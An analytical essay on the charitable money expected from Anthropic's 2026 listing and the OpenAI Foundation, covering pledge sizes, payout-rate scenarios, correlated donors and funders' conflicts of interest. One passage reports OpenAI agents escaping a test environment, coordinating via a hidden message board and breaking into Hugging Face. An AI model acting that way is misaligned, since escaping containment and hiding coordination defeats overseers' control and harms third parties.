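Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. A month earlier, the company had said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline.

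This rule makes the fund unusually sensitive to the share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. If that price is the baseline, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition would come at $124.50 a share. The existing shares would then be worth $105 billion and the new ones about $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund.

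Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts. About half of its 5,300 staff take part. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged $23 billion of stock and that the matches would add $53 billion, at $95 a share.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. But the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give.

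| Source | Value | After a 30% fall | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | $117 billion | A charity owns the shares and rights |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $49 billion | Anthropic owns the fund; no payout timetable |
| Anthropic staff pledges and matches | $66 billion | $46 billion | Most staff shares locked up until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | $78 billion | Not legally binding |
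| Total | $415 billion | $290 billion | |

The Anthropic figures use the listing price, and OpenAI's are from the end of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation could lose more than the table shows, because its rights to extra shares depend on a valuation milestone and may lose value faster than the shares. A 30% fall is quite possible. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed two trading days later at $87.64, 21% lower.

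Anthropic said in October that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). "Commit" overstates this, because the founders can revoke their pledges, which make up about 45% of Anthropic's part of the table at the listing price. Anthropic also wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so no outside charity has a claim on the fund's shares yet.

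Very little of Anthropic's money has reached working charities. The company has pledged $50 million to an account at the San Francisco Foundation, and the first $500,000 has gone to four local causes, including a food bank. It has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits.

Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' restrictions could last until November. The founders could start giving sooner because each sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The first announced gift from a founder will go to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children.

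OpenAI's history is a reason to be cautious about pledges. Its backers announced $1 billion in commitments when they founded it in 2015, but OpenAI says the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations.

### From $4 billion to $40 billion a year

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who runs work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Berger used a round figure of $400 billion in the Asterisk discussion. Ransohoff assumed the donors would spend 10% a year, which Berger thought was "not a crazy assumption". Reich replied that even in earlier waves of philanthropy, the wealthy had given away only about 1% or 1.5% a year.

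| Paid out each year | From $370 billion | From $400 billion | From $400 billion after a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $37 billion | $40 billion | $28 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $20 billion | $14 billion |
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 1% | $3.7 billion | $4 billion | $2.8 billion |

The payout rate affects giving far more than the share price does. Share prices would have to fall by at least 85% to reduce giving as much as a drop in the payout rate from 10% to 1.5%.

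Reich's percentages describe how much of their wealth rich people give, while Ransohoff's describe how quickly donors spend money they have already set aside for charity, so the two aren't quite comparable. Reich's range fits the founders best, since they still own their shares and can change their minds about giving. The OpenAI Foundation has to use its money for charitable purposes, but it can delay spending it. Berger expects it to become a private foundation eventually, with the usual 5% minimum annual payout.

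Using a different rate for each source gives a figure near the middle. If the OpenAI Foundation pays 5% of its $167 billion, the founders give 1.5% of their $112 billion, and staff put their pledges and matches into donor-advised funds that pay out 15%, the total is about $20 billion a year. This excludes the Public Benefit Fund, which has no minimum. If the OpenAI Foundation instead stays at $1 billion a year, the total falls to about $13 billion.

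The new donors may want to give sooner than their predecessors did. Reich pointed out that people who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years should spend now, while there are still problems that need their money. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said that AI wealth carries a sense of "extreme peril" that should make donors act sooner, but he noted that few technology executives have ever managed to give everything away.

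Berger compared $40 billion with the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, which were about the same size. So even if the optimistic forecast came true and donors spent all the money on foreign aid, they would only replace those cuts.

Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. If 5% did, the field would gain $2 billion a year under the high forecast, slightly more than all the funders on Manifund's list combined expect to give in 2026. Under the low forecast, it would gain $200 million a year, only a fifth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Anthropic has said that its safety research will stay inside the company. Its examples for the Public Benefit Fund concern workers who lose out to AI, large gifts to traditional nonprofits, and payments to particular groups of people.

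Some organisations are already spending in anticipation of new money. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work" from others. It has encouraged AI safety groups to grow early for similar reasons. If the new money is a year late, a group that has doubled its staff will have to ask Coefficient Giving for more or make people redundant. The FTX collapse showed that expected replacement funding can disappear quickly even after some of it has arrived, and the new money has not yet begun to arrive.

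### Many donors with the same shares

Donors steady a charity's income only if their fortunes don't all fall together. Suppose there are *n* donors whose giving is equally variable, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. They make a grantee's income as steady as this many fully independent donors would:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between donors, *r*, is 0.5, a thousand donors count as just under two independent donors, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 1/*r*. Roughly 2,650 Anthropic employees take part in the matching programme, and they all hold the same stock. If their correlation is 0.9, they count as 1.1 independent donors.

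OpenAI and Anthropic could each gain at the other's expense, so their donors' wealth won't be perfectly correlated. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. One day is weak evidence, however, and both companies would suffer if customers or lenders lost confidence in AI.

The older donors do little to reduce the field's dependence on AI money. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Meta, which also develops AI. He, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all early investors in Anthropic. The largest individual backers of AI safety therefore had a financial interest in a leading AI company well before its employees became rich.

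TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for auditing AI companies will shrink just as the case for auditing them grows stronger. Whether the case grows stronger depends on why the shares fall. If they fell after a serious accident, donors would have less money when outside scrutiny mattered most. If they fell because AI had stopped improving, some safety work would be less urgent and the loss of funding would do less harm, though grantees would have trouble paying salaries in either case.

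More donors can still bring more independent judgement, even when they own the same shares. A group that Coefficient Giving has turned down could approach hundreds of Anthropic employees and would need only a few to agree. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity in one of the areas that Good Ventures stopped funding. Meyer Shorb expects medium-sized donors to play an outsize role in animal work and has met a couple of Anthropic employees.

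How much the new donors add to the field's judgement depends on whose advice they follow. Berger expects them to defer to organisations like his for "well under 50 percent" of the money, partly because roughly half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions. Even a tenth of $40 billion a year would be $4 billion, twice what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving could therefore advise on far more money than it does now, even if it becomes a smaller part of philanthropy.

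Neither kind of independence helps much when a group's job is to find fault with OpenAI or Anthropic. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for a test that exposed a serious flaw, and OpenAI's value dropped by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.4 billion on its shares. That is more than the total of all the grants it approved in the past eight months. Its staff may be entirely willing to fund such a test, but ordinary donors don't have to weigh that kind of loss when making a grant.

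### Open Philanthropy and the two companies

AI safety donors had conflicts of interest long before either company was worth a trillion dollars. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who was a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

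Open Philanthropy justified the grant mainly as a way to gain influence at OpenAI. Karnofsky was to help oversee its work on safety and governance, and a donor who thinks a technology is dangerous has good reason to want a vote at a company building it. The grant came to almost a quarter of the donations that OpenAI actually received, though it seemed small at the time next to $1 billion in pledges.

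The influence didn't last. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The disclosure was unusually frank, but it didn't reduce the conflict of interest. Giving the board seat to a colleague with no family connection would have done so.

The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined them later. By Faisal's figures, each founder still has about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the listing price. A founder who gave away 80% of that would keep about $4 billion.

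None of this shows that anyone made an improper grant. Berger has been chief executive since 2023, and AI safety grants grew fastest after Karnofsky left.

A newer conflict of interest may matter more. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. If Anthropic's employees become its clients, its grantmakers will have a reason to avoid offending them when considering grants to the company's critics. Berger says that Coefficient Giving tries to be collegial with everyone. It exchanges information with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of Coefficient Giving's senior staff to run work on disease. Being friendly with both companies' donors protects Coefficient Giving from the charge of favouring one company, but it will not reassure someone who distrusts both.

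### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They have not publicly named the nonprofit, according to the *New York Times* report that Pollard cites.

Moving the shares to a nonprofit answers the simplest accusation, that the couple fund AI safety in ways that will make them richer. But a nonprofit that still holds the shares would have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and the couple may care about that as much as their own wealth. Selling the shares and putting the money into something unrelated to AI would remove that interest too. Until someone publishes the nonprofit's name, outsiders cannot check whether it has sold any shares, who controls it or which groups it funds.

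### Redwood's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to TNW.

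The previous November, Coefficient Giving had granted Redwood $36,566,000 for work that includes its research on AI control. Berger told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that the government AI safety institutes in America and Britain have had trouble keeping staff. By his account, Redwood is a good example of a funder of last resort succeeding, because donors had already paid for some outside investigators when a company needed them at short notice.

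Redwood's funding was better than having OpenAI pay its investigator's salary. But Redwood's main donors had been early investors in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, so readers could suspect Redwood of being too harsh on OpenAI. They could also suspect it of being too gentle, because OpenAI chose the investigators and decides whether to give them access again. There is no evidence of either bias, and Redwood worked jointly with METR, which gave each group a check on the other. OpenAI's control over access is probably a more serious problem than Redwood's funding, and it would remain even if Redwood's donors had no ties to AI companies.

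The funding problem could get worse in the next few years. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a quarter of OpenAI, says it wants to support independent testing. If it became a large funder of groups like Redwood, it would be paying them to investigate OpenAI.

### Safeguards

These funders face some outside oversight. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions when they approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and they acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Foundation must also file a public tax return, which is how reporters learned of its $167 billion. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company, so it need not publish its grants.

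Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in America or abroad. The promise does not cover the company's other money, and Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The company says it will reveal more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one candidate to oversee the fund. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes trustees who have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of its board. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If the trust controlled the fund's grants, the people choosing them would not own shares that the grants might hurt.

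Without waiting for a regulator, donors can sell AI shares as soon as the lock-ups allow, though they would miss any further rise, and publish which staff must stay out of which decisions. They can also give groups that audit AI companies several years of funding upfront, in cash. Suppose an auditor needs $10 million a year for five years. If a donor sets aside $50 million in Anthropic shares and the price drops by 30% before anyone sells them, the auditor is $15 million short and has to ask the donor for more. If the auditor already has the $50 million in its own bank account, it can publish whatever it finds about Anthropic and still pay its staff.
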